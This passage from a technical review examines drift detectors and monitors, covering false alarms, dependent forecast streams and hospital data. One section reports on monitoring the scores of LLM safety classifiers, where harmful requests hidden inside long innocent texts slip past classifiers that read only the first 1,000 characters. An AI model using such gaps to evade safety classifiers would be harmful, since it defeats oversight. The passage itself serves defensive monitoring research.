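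Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, also found that a detector's score can depend on the classifier it monitors. They used real electricity-market data with artificially altered labels and scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Page-Hinkley scored between 0 and 0.06 with four of the five classifiers tested and 0.78 with the fifth. The paper's conclusion that detectors rank in largely the same order for all classifiers holds for the best detectors, but a developer who chose or rejected Page-Hinkley after testing it with only one classifier could easily be misled.

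Better settings don't fully solve the problem. *What Changed?* also tried to tune each detector to raise no false alarms on a set of stationary streams. DDM and EDDM raised some at every setting tried. Page-Hinkley raised none only at a threshold so high that it missed all the changes in the harder streams. A reimplementation of WATCH raised none on the streams used for tuning, but it then raised false alarms on two of five new stationary streams, even at the highest threshold. Five streams are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but they show that a threshold can overfit the streams used to choose it.

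### Detectors without labels on real data

Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including road-surface, gas-sensor and electricity data. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing changes, then introduced one change at a random point in the second half. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. In each trial, a Hoeffding tree made predictions and learned from every case. They chose the settings for each dataset by tuning on the other six.

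The detector ABCD(X) uses only the inputs. SEED, which monitors the model's errors, was among the best overall. The table gives their F1 scores for abrupt changes.

| Change introduced | ABCD(X), inputs only | SEED, errors |
|---|---|---|
| The input columns swap places | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Cases with a high value of one input disappear | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Cases of one class become rarer | 0.00 | 0.30 |
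| One class receives the label of another | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The impossibility proof predicts the score of 0 for swapped labels, because the inputs stay the same. Cerqueira and colleagues give a similar explanation for the change in class frequency, but the proof does not cover that change, because removing examples of one class also changes the input distribution unless the classes have identical input distributions. A more sensitive detector could therefore have found some of these changes. The low score for missing high values is an even clearer sign of weak sensitivity, since that change affects the inputs directly.

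Most detectors also raised many false alarms. GMA, which follows a moving average of the errors, detected at least 97% of the changes, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. For gradual changes, even SEED's alarms were correct only 9% to 33% of the time. Some false alarms may have occurred because the tree's error rate changes as it learns. Shuffling the data had removed seasons and trends, so there might have been more false alarms with the data in its original order.

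*What Changed?* tested another detector that uses only inputs, D3, which trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. D3 detected a covariate shift after 1,000 observations and missed every concept change. The paper's own monitor trains two such classifiers, one with the labels and one without. If the labels help tell new cases from old ones, P(Y | X) has probably changed. This monitor raised no false alarms in 40 runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. It detected all 30 changes after 500 to 1,650 observations, while DDM's delays ranged from 21 to 660.

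Late labels delayed the detection of concept drift by exactly as long as the labels took to arrive. Detection took 1,300 observations with immediate labels and 3,300 when labels came 2,000 observations late. Covariate shifts took no longer to detect, because the part of the monitor that finds them needs no labels.

Telling the two kinds of change apart also saved labels. After a pure covariate shift, retraining at every alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

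### Thirty days of daily tests

Many older comparisons tested each detector once per shift. Singh cites *Failing Loudly*, a 2019 study by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, as an example. Singh instead simulated 30 days of monitoring, drawing each day's batch at random from a dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 variables, such as age and occupation. The underlying distribution did not change during these 30 days, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated each setting with five random seeds.

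| Cases per day | Mean days with a false alarm, population stability index | Mean days with a false alarm, Kolmogorov-Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 of 30 | 0.4 of 30 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The population stability index depends on batch size because chance makes the bins of a small sample uneven. With ten equally common bins and a large reference sample, the index averages about 9/n for a batch of n cases when nothing has changed. For 50 cases that is 0.18, just below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. Under a standard approximation, each variable has a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the 14 variables are independent and any one of them can trigger an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm each day is 99.8%.

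With 100 cases, the same calculation predicts false alarms on only about 7 of 30 days, but Singh counted 29. Rare values probably explain part of the gap, because the logarithm in the index becomes very large when a bin is nearly empty. Developers can avoid unexpected false alarms by drawing many batches from their own reference data and setting the threshold from the results, instead of using 0.2 for every batch size.

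Five seeds are enough to establish such a large effect, but too few to distinguish among the better detectors. Each detector was tested on 1,500 simulated days across all ten batch sizes. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised alarms on 11 of those days, maximum mean discrepancy on 9, and a related kernel method on 17.

Singh reports in the abstract that a Bonferroni correction reduced both false alarms and sensitivity, but the tables do not support this. For all three tests, the rows with and without the correction are identical at every batch size, and the table of detection rates has no corrected rows. The appendix gives the corrected level for 14 variables as about 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov results appear to have been corrected in both rows, since without a correction 14 independent tests at 5% would raise an alarm on about half of all days. This may be because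 alibi-detect, one of the libraries Singh used, applies the correction to this test by default. The kernel methods test all variables together, so they have no separate daily tests to correct for.

To measure detection, Singh gradually raised people's ages over ten days, with 200 cases per day. When the total rise was 20 years, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of days and the population stability index on 84%. Maximum mean discrepancy, which had one of the lowest false-alarm rates, raised none. It combines all the variables into one distance, and some variables in this dataset have values in the thousands. Unless developers rescale these variables, they can hide a 20-year change in age.

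### Safety classifiers for language models

Companies that use safety classifiers to flag harmful prompts to language models rarely get correct labels quickly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) therefore monitors only the scores of four such classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small text models, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with eight to nine billion parameters.

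Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, known jailbreaks, or requests in Singlish. The monitor used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. The monitor detected the change in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). With a window of 100, the mean delay was about 40 prompts.

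All 800 streams eventually set off an alarm. In the 106 failures, the monitor raised an alarm before the change, on the matching quiet stream, or both. Leong set the threshold at the 97th percentile of the highest values in 50 quiet streams, so the two or three most extreme streams largely determined it. False-alarm rates on quiet streams of 500 prompts ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates are not fully independent of the data used to set the threshold, because the prompts in the quiet test streams also appeared in one of those 50 streams.

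The experiment measures whether the monitor detects a change in the classifier's scores, not whether the classifier has become less accurate. Most prompts before the change are harmless and most after it are harmful, so a perfect classifier will produce very different scores after the change and trigger an alarm. A classifier that failed completely and rated every new prompt as harmless might not trigger an alarm.

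In one of the five shifts, an alarm was weak evidence of harm. Leong hid harmful requests inside long, innocent texts, but the software passed only the first 1,000 characters of each to the classifiers. For 200 of the 300 texts, the classifiers received only innocent material. The monitor still raised alarms after an average of 25 to 47 prompts, depending on the classifier.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also caused alarms. Leong assembled 3,768 prompts from five sources, including creative writing, computer code and longer conversations, and scored them with DeBERTa. With a threshold chosen on uniform traffic, the mixed prompts raised the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Choosing the threshold on mixed traffic instead lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong had first removed prompts that the classifier mistakenly rated as harmful, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts, so unfiltered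 traffic might have caused even more alarms. For a CUSUM detector, two runs of what was meant to be the same experiment gave false-alarm rates of nearly 100% and 6.6%, and Leong could not explain the difference.

The study also shows that a comparison can easily favour one monitor by accident. In an earlier version, Leong reported that a betting monitor detected weak shifts better than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor. With 30% of the prompts replaced, the betting monitor detected all ten shifts and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor detected only four. But the betting monitor's reference was the mean of 500 scores, while the other monitor had a reference sample of only 100. When Leong gave both monitors the same 500 scores, both detected all ten shifts and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor was faster, so Leong withdrew the claim.

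Estimating the reference also weakened the betting monitor's guarantee. In simulations of 500 prompts without a change, its false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true mean and between 1.0% and 4.5% with a mean estimated from 500 scores. The rate with an estimated mean was still below the nominal 5%, but it could be higher on a longer stream.

After an alarm, Leong tried to repair the classifiers' prediction sets by reweighting the reference cases, as WATCH does for its p-values. Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish old prompts from new ones using the classifier's internal representation, which has between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt. Reference cases that resembled the new prompts received more weight, with weights limited to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new perfectly, so every reference case received the minimum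 weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to no reweighting.

The separation may have little to do with a real shift. When Leong randomly split unchanged data from Text-Moderation into "old" and "new", the regression was right on 94% of the cases it had trained on but did little better than chance on others. Each prompt was represented by more numbers than there were prompts, so the regression could memorise the split. For the jailbreak prompts, compressing the representation to 32 numbers raised the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5%, close to the 90% target. Leong did not measure this improvement for the other shifts. Developers who use estimated weights in a monitor can run the same random split first. If the weights are far from equal on unchanged data, they may not reflect a real shift on new data either.

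### Monitors that test a whole set of models

Some systems come with an explicit model of how they should behave. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) uses the example of a robot that moves left or right along a line. In the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. The null hypothesis is that the true probability stays within this range at every step, though it may vary with the robot's position and history. Successive positions depend on one another, so exchangeability would be the wrong assumption.

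A bet must be fair for every probability in the range. Suppose the robot tries to move right, and the bettor receives 1.1 times her stake if it succeeds and 0.4 times if it fails. At the upper limit of 85%, her average payoff is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, and it is lower for every other probability in the range. If a wind to the right raises the success rate to 95%, her wealth grows by about 4.5% per step and passes 20 after roughly 67 steps.

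Kurečka and colleagues tested several such monitors in 925 cases, running each case 300 times for 10,000 steps. In 90 cases the monitors received the exact model, and in another 58 the true behaviour lay within the permitted range. The false-alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit in all 148 cases. If the true rates had been exactly 5%, many of the measured rates would have exceeded the limit by chance, so the monitors were evidently more cautious than the guarantee requires. The proof already covers these cases, so the experiment mainly checks that the software implements it correctly.

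The monitors differed much more in their miss rates. Kurečka and colleagues counted only the 210,221 runs in which a monitor given the true behaviour raised an alarm. Their own monitor, which averages over 300 betting strategies, missed 5.0% of these. A monitor that bets only on how well the model's predictions score missed 15.8%, and one that learns the probabilities separately for every position missed 21.5%.

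The robot example shows why. A monitor that learns each position separately has to relearn the effect of the same wind at each one. A monitor that uses only the predicted probabilities can miss the wind. With the wind, moves to the right fail 5% of the time and moves to the left fail 45% of the time. If the robot chooses each direction equally often, 25% of its moves fail overall, which matches a model that predicts a 75% success rate.

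A monitor that also received the robot's coordinates could learn that the robot drifts to the right everywhere. In the 25 cases with robots on a line or grid, it detected nearly twice as many discrepancies as the version without coordinates, and 5.6 times as many as the monitor that learned each position separately. All of these monitors have the same bound on false alarms, so developers can't use the bound to choose among them.

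## Replays on recorded forecast streams

Two studies led by Weijia Han show that the same monitor can behave differently on simulated and recorded streams. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a conformal test martingale to guard a system that corrects forecasts as it runs. The monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs on recorded data. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) then examined the system part by part to find the causes.

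### The forecasting system

Three frozen models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, produce the forecasts. They can forecast new series without retraining. At every step, each model uses the last 96 values of a series to forecast the next 96. The five recorded streams cover electricity use, road traffic, weather, and the oil temperature of electrical transformers, with one temperature stream sampled hourly (ETTh2) and another every 15 minutes (ETTm1). The test portions have between 12,922 and 52,117 steps.

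A corrector multiplies each of the 96 forecast values by a slope and adds an intercept. If a model's forecasts for four hours ahead are usually two degrees too low, the intercept for that forecast should rise towards two. The corrector is a Kalman filter, which updates the 96 slopes and 96 intercepts when the true values arrive. It also estimates the uncertainty in these parameters, and a new error changes them more when that uncertainty is high. In the main runs, the filter received all 96 true values immediately after each forecast, which is possible only in a replay. In other runs, it received them 96 steps later, as it would in real use.

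The monitor's score is the sum of the 96 squared errors of a corrected forecast, each divided by the filter's predicted variance. The monitor ranks each new score among the last 250 to get a p-value, p, and bets with an average of 19 power bets κp^(κ−1), with κ from 0.05 to 0.95. It raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20, which corresponds to α = 5%, and then resets wealth to 1.

Each alarm starts a 50-step recovery period, meant to help the filter adapt to a lasting change. The system quadruples the filter's uncertainty, temporarily lets the slopes and intercepts change faster, and uses a fixed rate for forgetting old data. A spike check limits or skips the update after a single extreme score, but the system turns this check off during recovery.

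### Alarms in every run

The 135 runs combine three models, five streams, three random seeds and three versions of the system: one with the full response to alarms, one in which an alarm only turns off the spike check, and one that replaces the Kalman filter with a simpler learning method, stochastic gradient descent. The first alarm came after a median of 460 steps, and each run had between 18 and 1,340 alarms. If the scores had been exchangeable and the textbook bound had applied, the expected number of runs with an alarm would have been at most about seven. When Han and Qu fed independent synthetic scores to the same software, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

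The recorded streams are called "clean" only because the researchers had not corrupted the data. Electricity use, traffic and weather all have cycles, and some may have changed permanently during the recording, so some alarms may be correct. Nobody has marked the true changes, so 135 out of 135 is not a false-alarm rate. The result also does not contradict Ville's inequality, which gives no guarantee for streams that are not exchangeable. But a monitor that raises dozens of alarms on every stream is of little use to the people who have to respond to them.

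The monitor differs from the textbook martingale in using a sliding window and resetting its wealth. To check whether these changes were responsible, Han and colleagues replayed saved scores through a textbook martingale, with a growing reference and no resets. Its wealth reached 20 in all 180 runs, compared with an expected nine at most under exchangeability. A stricter threshold barely helped, since in the 90 runs where they varied it, wealth reached one million every time and 100 million in 80 runs.

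The choice of bet made more difference. With κ = 0.1 alone, wealth reached 20 in only 5 of the 90 runs. However, that bet reduces wealth on every p-value above 0.077. By 60% of the way through each run, log-wealth was more than 10,000 nats below the threshold, so the monitor would almost certainly have missed a real change.

### Overlapping labels

Suppose a model forecasts the next 96 hours and issues a new forecast every hour. Two consecutive forecasts are scored against 95 of the same true values, so a single unusual hour can raise 96 consecutive scores.

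Han and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the forecasts are as good as possible and the remaining noise is independent from hour to hour. Each score is then a sum of 96 independent squared noise terms, divided by a constant. Scores k steps apart share 96 − k of these terms, so their correlation is

(96 − k)/96 for k up to 96, and 0 after that.

Neighbouring scores share 99% of their terms, and scores 48 steps apart share 50%. Such scores are not exchangeable, even though the data distribution never changes. Exchangeability would require the first and second scores to have the same joint distribution as the first and the 97th, but the first and second share 95 terms, while the first and the 97th share none and are independent.

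This dependence can increase a bettor's wealth even if the bet wasn't designed to exploit it. With the bet 0.5p^(−0.5), a p-value of 0.05 multiplies wealth by about 2.24, so four in a row raise it from 1 to 25. If the p-values were independent, the probability of four given steps all having values of 0.05 or less would be 1 in 160,000. With overlapping labels, one unusually high score tends to be followed by many more, so the bettor wins repeatedly on almost the same evidence.

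To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated pairs of streams that differed only in their noise. One stream in each pair drew fresh noise for every forecast, and the other reused the noise from the shared hours. They ran each setting 60 times, with 20,000 steps per run.

| Scoring rule | Noise in the labels | Runs in which the textbook martingale reached 20 | Share reaching 20 with every 96th score |
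|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the truth | Fresh | 2 or 3 of 60 | 1.3% |
| Fixed at the truth | Reused | 58 or 59 of 60 | 0.9% |
| Corrector still learning | Fresh | 1 or 2 of 60 | 1.3% |
| Corrector still learning | Reused | 54 or 55 of 60 | 0.3% |

The counts vary slightly with random tie-breaking. The last column averages over all 96 possible starting points. When the labels overlapped, blocks with the same number of *consecutive* scores reached 20 in more than 70% of cases, so having fewer scores does not fully explain the improvement from spacing.

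If the scoring rule is fixed at the truth, the proof holds again when the scores are spaced 96 steps apart. These scores depend on separate sets of noise terms, so they are independent and Ville's inequality applies. The proof does not cover a corrector that is still learning, because its slopes and intercepts carry information from earlier labels into later scores.

Spacing the scores 96 steps apart loses little information about their average. With these correlations, the variance of an average over a long stretch is about 96 times what it would be for independent scores, so 9,600 overlapping scores estimate the average about as precisely as the 100 independent ones that remain after spacing. But the monitor can then raise an alarm only once every 96 steps, or every four days on hourly data.

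Spacing out the scores helped on the recorded streams but did not solve the problem. With immediate labels, 63% of short sequences of consecutive scores reached 20, compared with 3.2% of spaced sequences of the same length. With delayed labels, the shares were 67% and 4.4%. On the weather stream, however, 13% of spaced sequences still reached 20 with immediate labels, and 19% did with delayed labels.

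In live operation, the original monitor raised alarms in all 45 runs, with both immediate and delayed labels. A monitor that used every 96th score raised alarms in 11 runs with immediate labels and 10 with delayed labels, mostly because it tested less often. It raised 2.0 alarms per thousand scores with immediate labels and 3.3 with delayed labels, compared with 3.5 and 4.0 for the original monitor.

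### A noise estimate that has not settled

Overlap was only one cause of the false alarms. Han and Qu also ran the whole system on synthetic streams with fresh noise and no changes, and it raised 33 to 42 alarms in each of 60 runs. The first alarm always came within 67 steps of the start of monitoring.

Han and colleagues repeated this experiment with 22 variants of the system. In each of the 11 variants where the filter kept estimating the noise level after the standard warm-up, the martingale raised an alarm in all 60 runs. In the 8 variants with a fixed noise level, it raised an alarm in 1 to 3 of 60 runs.

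The filter's noise estimate starts far too high and falls gradually. After the 500-step warm-up, it is still about three times the true value. Because each score is divided by this estimate, the scores rise as it falls, from an average of about 90 over the first tenth of the monitored run to 96 over the last. Each new score therefore tends to rank above most earlier ones, which makes the p-values small and increases the bettor's wealth. A constant error in the estimate does not have this effect, because ranks do not depend on the overall scale. When the filter kept its warm-up estimate throughout, the average score was 30 instead of 96, but the ranks were not affected by the difference in scale.

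A warm-up of 2,000 steps eliminated these alarms in all 60 runs. It could not have solved the problem on the recorded streams, though, because even with a fixed noise estimate, the monitor raised an alarm there in all 45 runs with immediate labels and all 45 with delayed labels.

### Errors that persist without any correction

Han and colleagues next removed the corrector and scored the frozen models' own errors. The textbook martingale reached 20 in all 45 runs when they scaled the errors by their size in the training data, and still did in 39 when they scaled them by the errors of the last 250 steps.

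Forecast errors can persist even when no two scores share a label. If a model misses the start of a heatwave, its forecast at noon on Saturday for noon on Monday will be too low, and so will its forecast at 1 p.m. on Saturday for 1 p.m. on Monday. For a typical forecast distance, the correlation between successive errors ranged from 0.72 to 0.98 across streams.

The researchers also scored each of the 96 forecast distances separately, which removes the overlap. With scaling by recent errors, 2,991 of the 4,320 sequences reached 20. One-step-ahead forecasts were the least troublesome for many streams because their successive errors were only weakly correlated, but 12 of 45 sequences still reached 20.

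A shuffling experiment gives some indication of how many alarms might reflect lasting change. Han and colleagues shuffled the frozen models' errors and reran the corrector. When they shuffled each whole stream, the martingale reached 20 in only 5 of 45 runs with immediate labels and 8 of 45 with delayed labels. When they shuffled only within blocks of 2,048 steps, it reached 20 in 9 and 10 runs, respectively.

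Shuffling within blocks preserves changes that last much longer than a block (12 weeks for hourly data). Most of the original alarms therefore probably came from shorter patterns, such as overlapping labels, persistent errors and daily cycles. This is not conclusive, because the corrector may have adjusted for some slower changes before they affected the scores.

### Other monitors on the same streams

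E-detectors did not solve the problem. Han and Qu built versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts from the same bets and replayed the saved p-values through them. Both raised alarms in all 135 runs, even at a threshold of 100,000. The bets are fair when the p-values are independent and uniform, but the p-values from these streams were not.

A CUSUM detector outside the betting framework did somewhat better. Han and colleagues set its threshold from the first 6,000 scores of each run. When they ignored the correlation between scores, the detector raised an alarm in all 180 runs, after a median of 167 steps. When they allowed for correlation by estimating the long-run variance, it raised an alarm in 144 of the 180 runs, after a median of 5,076 steps. The 36 runs without an alarm were all of the runs on ETTh2.

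Allowing for dependence is difficult even with 6,000 reference scores. Several of the calibrations tested raised too many false alarms on independent data, including one that raised them in 62 of 100 runs. The calibration that produced the figure of 144 raised false alarms in about 11% of runs.

They also replayed WATCH, which reweights the reference data when the inputs shift, using 12 summary features of the preceding 96 values to describe the inputs. WATCH reached 20 in all 180 runs, after a median of 25 steps, and in 141 of them it reached 20 before the reweighting had begun. On three streams, once the reweighting began, the old and new inputs were so easy to tell apart that nearly all the weight fell on a single reference case. The researchers chose the features themselves, so other settings might work better.

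The replays did not include monitors that test a limit on a model's risk. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas requires independent cases, so its proof would not apply to these streams. The betting monitor of Timans and colleagues allows dependence, but its null hypothesis is that the expected loss at every step, given the past, stays within the limit. With overlapping labels revealed immediately, a large loss makes the next one almost certain to be large too. Any run of large losses could then violate the null hypothesis, even if the average loss over the whole stream were acceptable.

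### How the alarms damaged the forecasts

The needless alarms mattered more because the response to them was harmful. On the weather stream, the corrector's errors were small until about step 18,400, then rose to a sharp peak at step 18,536. The frozen models' errors showed no comparable rise, so the correction had caused it.

With TimesFM 2.5, the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps during this period. The repeated alarms kept the recovery measures active. At the peak, the squared error was about 115,000, compared with 9,800 for the corrector without a monitor. The mean squared error over the whole stream rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two models, all six runs of the full system diverged, meaning their running error exceeded 100 times that of a simple seasonal forecast.

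Han and Qu tested the parts of the response separately. Quadrupling the uncertainty at each alarm alone made all six runs diverge. Letting the slopes and intercepts change faster, without the quadrupling, caused no divergence in nine runs. Han and colleagues later removed just the quadrupling from the full response. Across 450 runs with immediate labels, most of them with deliberately corrupted data, this cut the number that diverged from 60 to 1.

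The alarms also disabled the spike check when it might have helped. The filter was in recovery at the peak, so it made a normal update. However, keeping the check on raised the number of diverging runs from 1 to 47 out of 450 in a version of the system without the quadrupling.

The spike check was the most useful component, and it did not need the martingale. Han and Qu added isolated spikes to 5% of the labels, which more than quadrupled the unguarded corrector's error on ETTh2 and traffic. With the spike check but no response to lasting drift, the error rose by only 15% on ETTh2 and 11% on traffic. A fixed cutoff with no martingale limited the increase to 5% on every stream when labels were immediate. This cutoff had a poor statistical basis, since it treated a median of 34% of clean steps as spikes when the nominal rate was 0.1%, but it protected the forecasts well against isolated label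 spikes.

The drift response did not help even with the changes it was meant for. On a synthetic stream with known changes, the full system took an average of 128 to 155 steps to recover, depending on the seed, while the unguarded corrector took 95 to 128. The full system's final error was also about four times as large as the corrector's.

### Results with delayed labels

When the labels arrived 96 steps late, every run of the three original versions still had an alarm, because successive labels overlap just as much when they are late. The extreme damage mostly disappeared, with 2 of 450 runs of the full system diverging instead of 60. On clean weather data no run diverged, but the monitor still made the corrected forecasts worse for all three models. For TimesFM 2.5, the error rose from 0.52 without the monitor to about 1.2 with it.

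With delayed labels, this corrector was less accurate than the frozen model for all 15 combinations of model and stream, with a median increase in error of 60%, so there was little reason to protect it. Han and colleagues also tried using each new value as soon as it arrived to update the corrections for all 96 forecast distances, but the corrector was still less accurate than the frozen model in 14 of the 15 combinations. Its gains in the main runs had depended on seeing future values, 95 of which were also part of the next forecast.

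Another published corrector, ORCA, reduced the error by 5% to 29% for all 12 combinations outside the weather stream, even with delayed labels. The textbook martingale still reached 20 on ORCA's errors in all 45 runs. Alarms therefore also occur with correctors that improve forecasts.

### How a correction hides a change

Han and colleagues also shifted all labels by a fixed amount, starting 60% of the way through each test stream. The original monitor raised so many alarms even without this shift that its alarms were almost useless for detecting it. With immediate labels and the smaller of two shifts, the full system raised an alarm within 96 steps of the change in 54% of runs. In ordinary operation, 53% of its alarms were followed by another within 96 steps.

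Spacing out the scores removed most of the background alarms. But the corrector adapted to the shift within about 96 steps, so a monitor that used every 96th score received at most one high value. The frozen model's errors gave a much clearer signal. After the smaller shift, their scores stayed at 14 to 17 times the earlier average for at least 2,000 steps.

An e-detector with a threshold of 400, applied to every 96th score from the frozen models, detected the smaller shift within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. It raised no alarms over the same period in 45 matching streams without the shift. On the corrected models' scores, it detected none of the 45 shifts. Its average run length is still not guaranteed, because the frozen models' errors are dependent.

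In live operation, the frozen-model monitor raised an alarm before the end of the stream in 43 of 45 runs with the shift and 8 of 45 without it. The median delay was 405 steps with immediate labels and 501 with delayed labels, or about 17 and 21 days on hourly data.

Developers cannot determine from an alarm alone whether the corrector should keep learning from new labels. It should stop if the labels are temporarily corrupted, but adapt if the world has changed. In the experiments, switching to the frozen model's forecasts for 480 steps after an alarm reduced the error by about 30% when a block of 5% of the labels was corrupted. After a genuine shift, the same response multiplied the error by 6.7 with immediate labels and by 2.0 with delayed ones. The monitor could not distinguish the two cases because both began with a sudden shift in the labels.

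### How far the results extend

The 135 runs cover only 15 combinations of model and stream, based on five recordings. Changing the seed mainly changes the random numbers used in the p-values, while the recorded data and frozen forecasts stay the same. Without the martingale, clean runs with different seeds agreed to eight significant figures. The second study reran the first study's experiments instead of collecting new streams, and both studies come from the same group and concentrate on one family of correctors. These limits apply to the alarm counts but not to the proof about overlapping labels.

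Prati and de Faria (2026) found that label shift can also cause false alarms. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, they tested detectors on synthetic streams and four real datasets. Detectors based on the overall error rate raised excess false alarms under this shift, but one that tracked each class's error rate separately did not.

Dependence between successive labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, studied the Australian electricity data on which Gama and colleagues tested DDM. Successive labels in these data are often the same, so a classifier does well if it often starts over with recent cases. She found that accuracy rose with the number of alarms even when the alarms were random. The gain that Gama and colleagues obtained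 by retraining after DDM's alarms is therefore not evidence that those alarms came at the right times.

Many simulated streams have no serial correlation, so they cannot reveal the problems it causes for detectors. *CaDrift* (2026) reports that three popular stream generators, RandomRBF, SEAConcepts and Sine, produce none in either inputs or labels. A detector can perform well on all three and still raise constant alarms on hourly temperatures, which are serially correlated.

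Removing all dependence before looking for drift does not solve the problem either. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) argues that drift creates dependence over time, and that one sudden change can leave a long run of correlated errors. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) concludes that stationarity is the wrong definition of "no drift" for dependent data and proposes alternatives. Developers therefore have to decide which patterns count as normal before they can choose a null hypothesis.

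Several methods correct for dependent data, but most serve a purpose other than monitoring. Stocker and colleagues describe four ways to improve prediction intervals for time series: reweighting old cases, replacing them with recent ones, adjusting the target miss rate, and treating whole blocks of data as exchangeable. The block method is the closest fit for monitoring, but developers would still have to show that the blocks are exchangeable.

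*Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (2026) derives tests for continuous monitoring that are meant to remain valid at all times. It approximates the running sum of a dependent, possibly nonstationary series by a Gaussian process. As with other central limit theorems, the approximation improves as data accumulate, so the tests offer less protection against early false alarms than Ville's inequality does for fair bets.

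For any monitor on dependent data, Han and Qu recommend reporting the number of alarms on clean recorded data, testing the software on data that satisfy the null hypothesis, and measuring dependence. The first check is the most informative. Their own software passed the second, with at most one alarm in 60 runs, but passing does not rule out frequent false alarms on recorded data. Measures of dependence can overstate the risk of false alarms. In one synthetic experiment, a standard test found correlation between the p-values in 58 of 60 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in only two.

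## Observations of deployed systems

Operators of deployed systems rarely know when a change truly occurred. COVID-19 is a partial exception, because hospitals can date its arrival to within a few weeks. Two Canadian studies retrospectively ran drift detectors on hospital records from that period, so they show how a detector would have reacted to a real disruption, but not how staff would have responded to its alarms.

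### Hospital data during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group near Toronto took between 2016 and 2020. A classifier checked the X-rays for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The drift detector reduced each image to 512 numbers and combined those with the classifier's predictions. It then used maximum mean discrepancy to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods.

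The detector reacted to the arrival of COVID-19 and to the end of the first wave, but with a delay. Some delay was inevitable because new patients enter a 30-day period gradually. Early in the pandemic, when the hospitals took too few X-rays, Kore and colleagues also had to lengthen the periods. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it, barely changed.

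By that measure the shift was benign, but the measure was coarse because it averaged over all 14 findings. In experiments with artificial changes, the scores for single findings moved more than the average. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it may make more mistakes when the reports change. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* discusses the same disagreement between signals and what action it justifies.

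Kore and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to evaluate the model again. They point out that a routine audit can also become outdated. Suppose a model's alerts are false for 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women every month. The audit gives a rate of about 9%. If women come to make up 90% of patients, the true rate is about 19%, but the audit still gives 9% until the hospital changes the sample.

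Detection depended heavily on sample size. When Kore and colleagues artificially added male patients, the detector's p-value fell below 5% with 4,000 images per sample and a 40% addition, but with 500 images it never fell below 10%. The COVID-19 replay also used 500 images, so it could detect only large changes. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000. Sensitivity also varied between patient groups. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. The study did not correct the p-values for repeated testing.

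Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector applied maximum mean discrepancy to the model's predictions alone, so it needed no labels. It found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. With a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, it raised alarms in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A long comparison period can evidently dilute a change that lasts only a few weeks.

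The moving window brings back the problem of repeated testing. It produced roughly 540 tests between March 2019 and August 2020, so at a 5% level we would expect about 27 false alarms even if nothing had changed. Neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 days, so the false alarms would tend to come in runs that look like lasting shifts.

Some of the changes were in routine testing. At one hospital, doctors began ordering two blood tests less often, and the detector reacted to both changes. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. (The paper is inconsistent about which test declined in 2015 and which in 2018.) Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive heart test, which caused no detectable shift.

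Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model whenever the detector detected drift, and report that this raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with a model they left unchanged. That figure is hard to believe because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. But on data from 2019 and 2020, the diagnostic groups the paper gives results for had values between 0.75 and 0.87.

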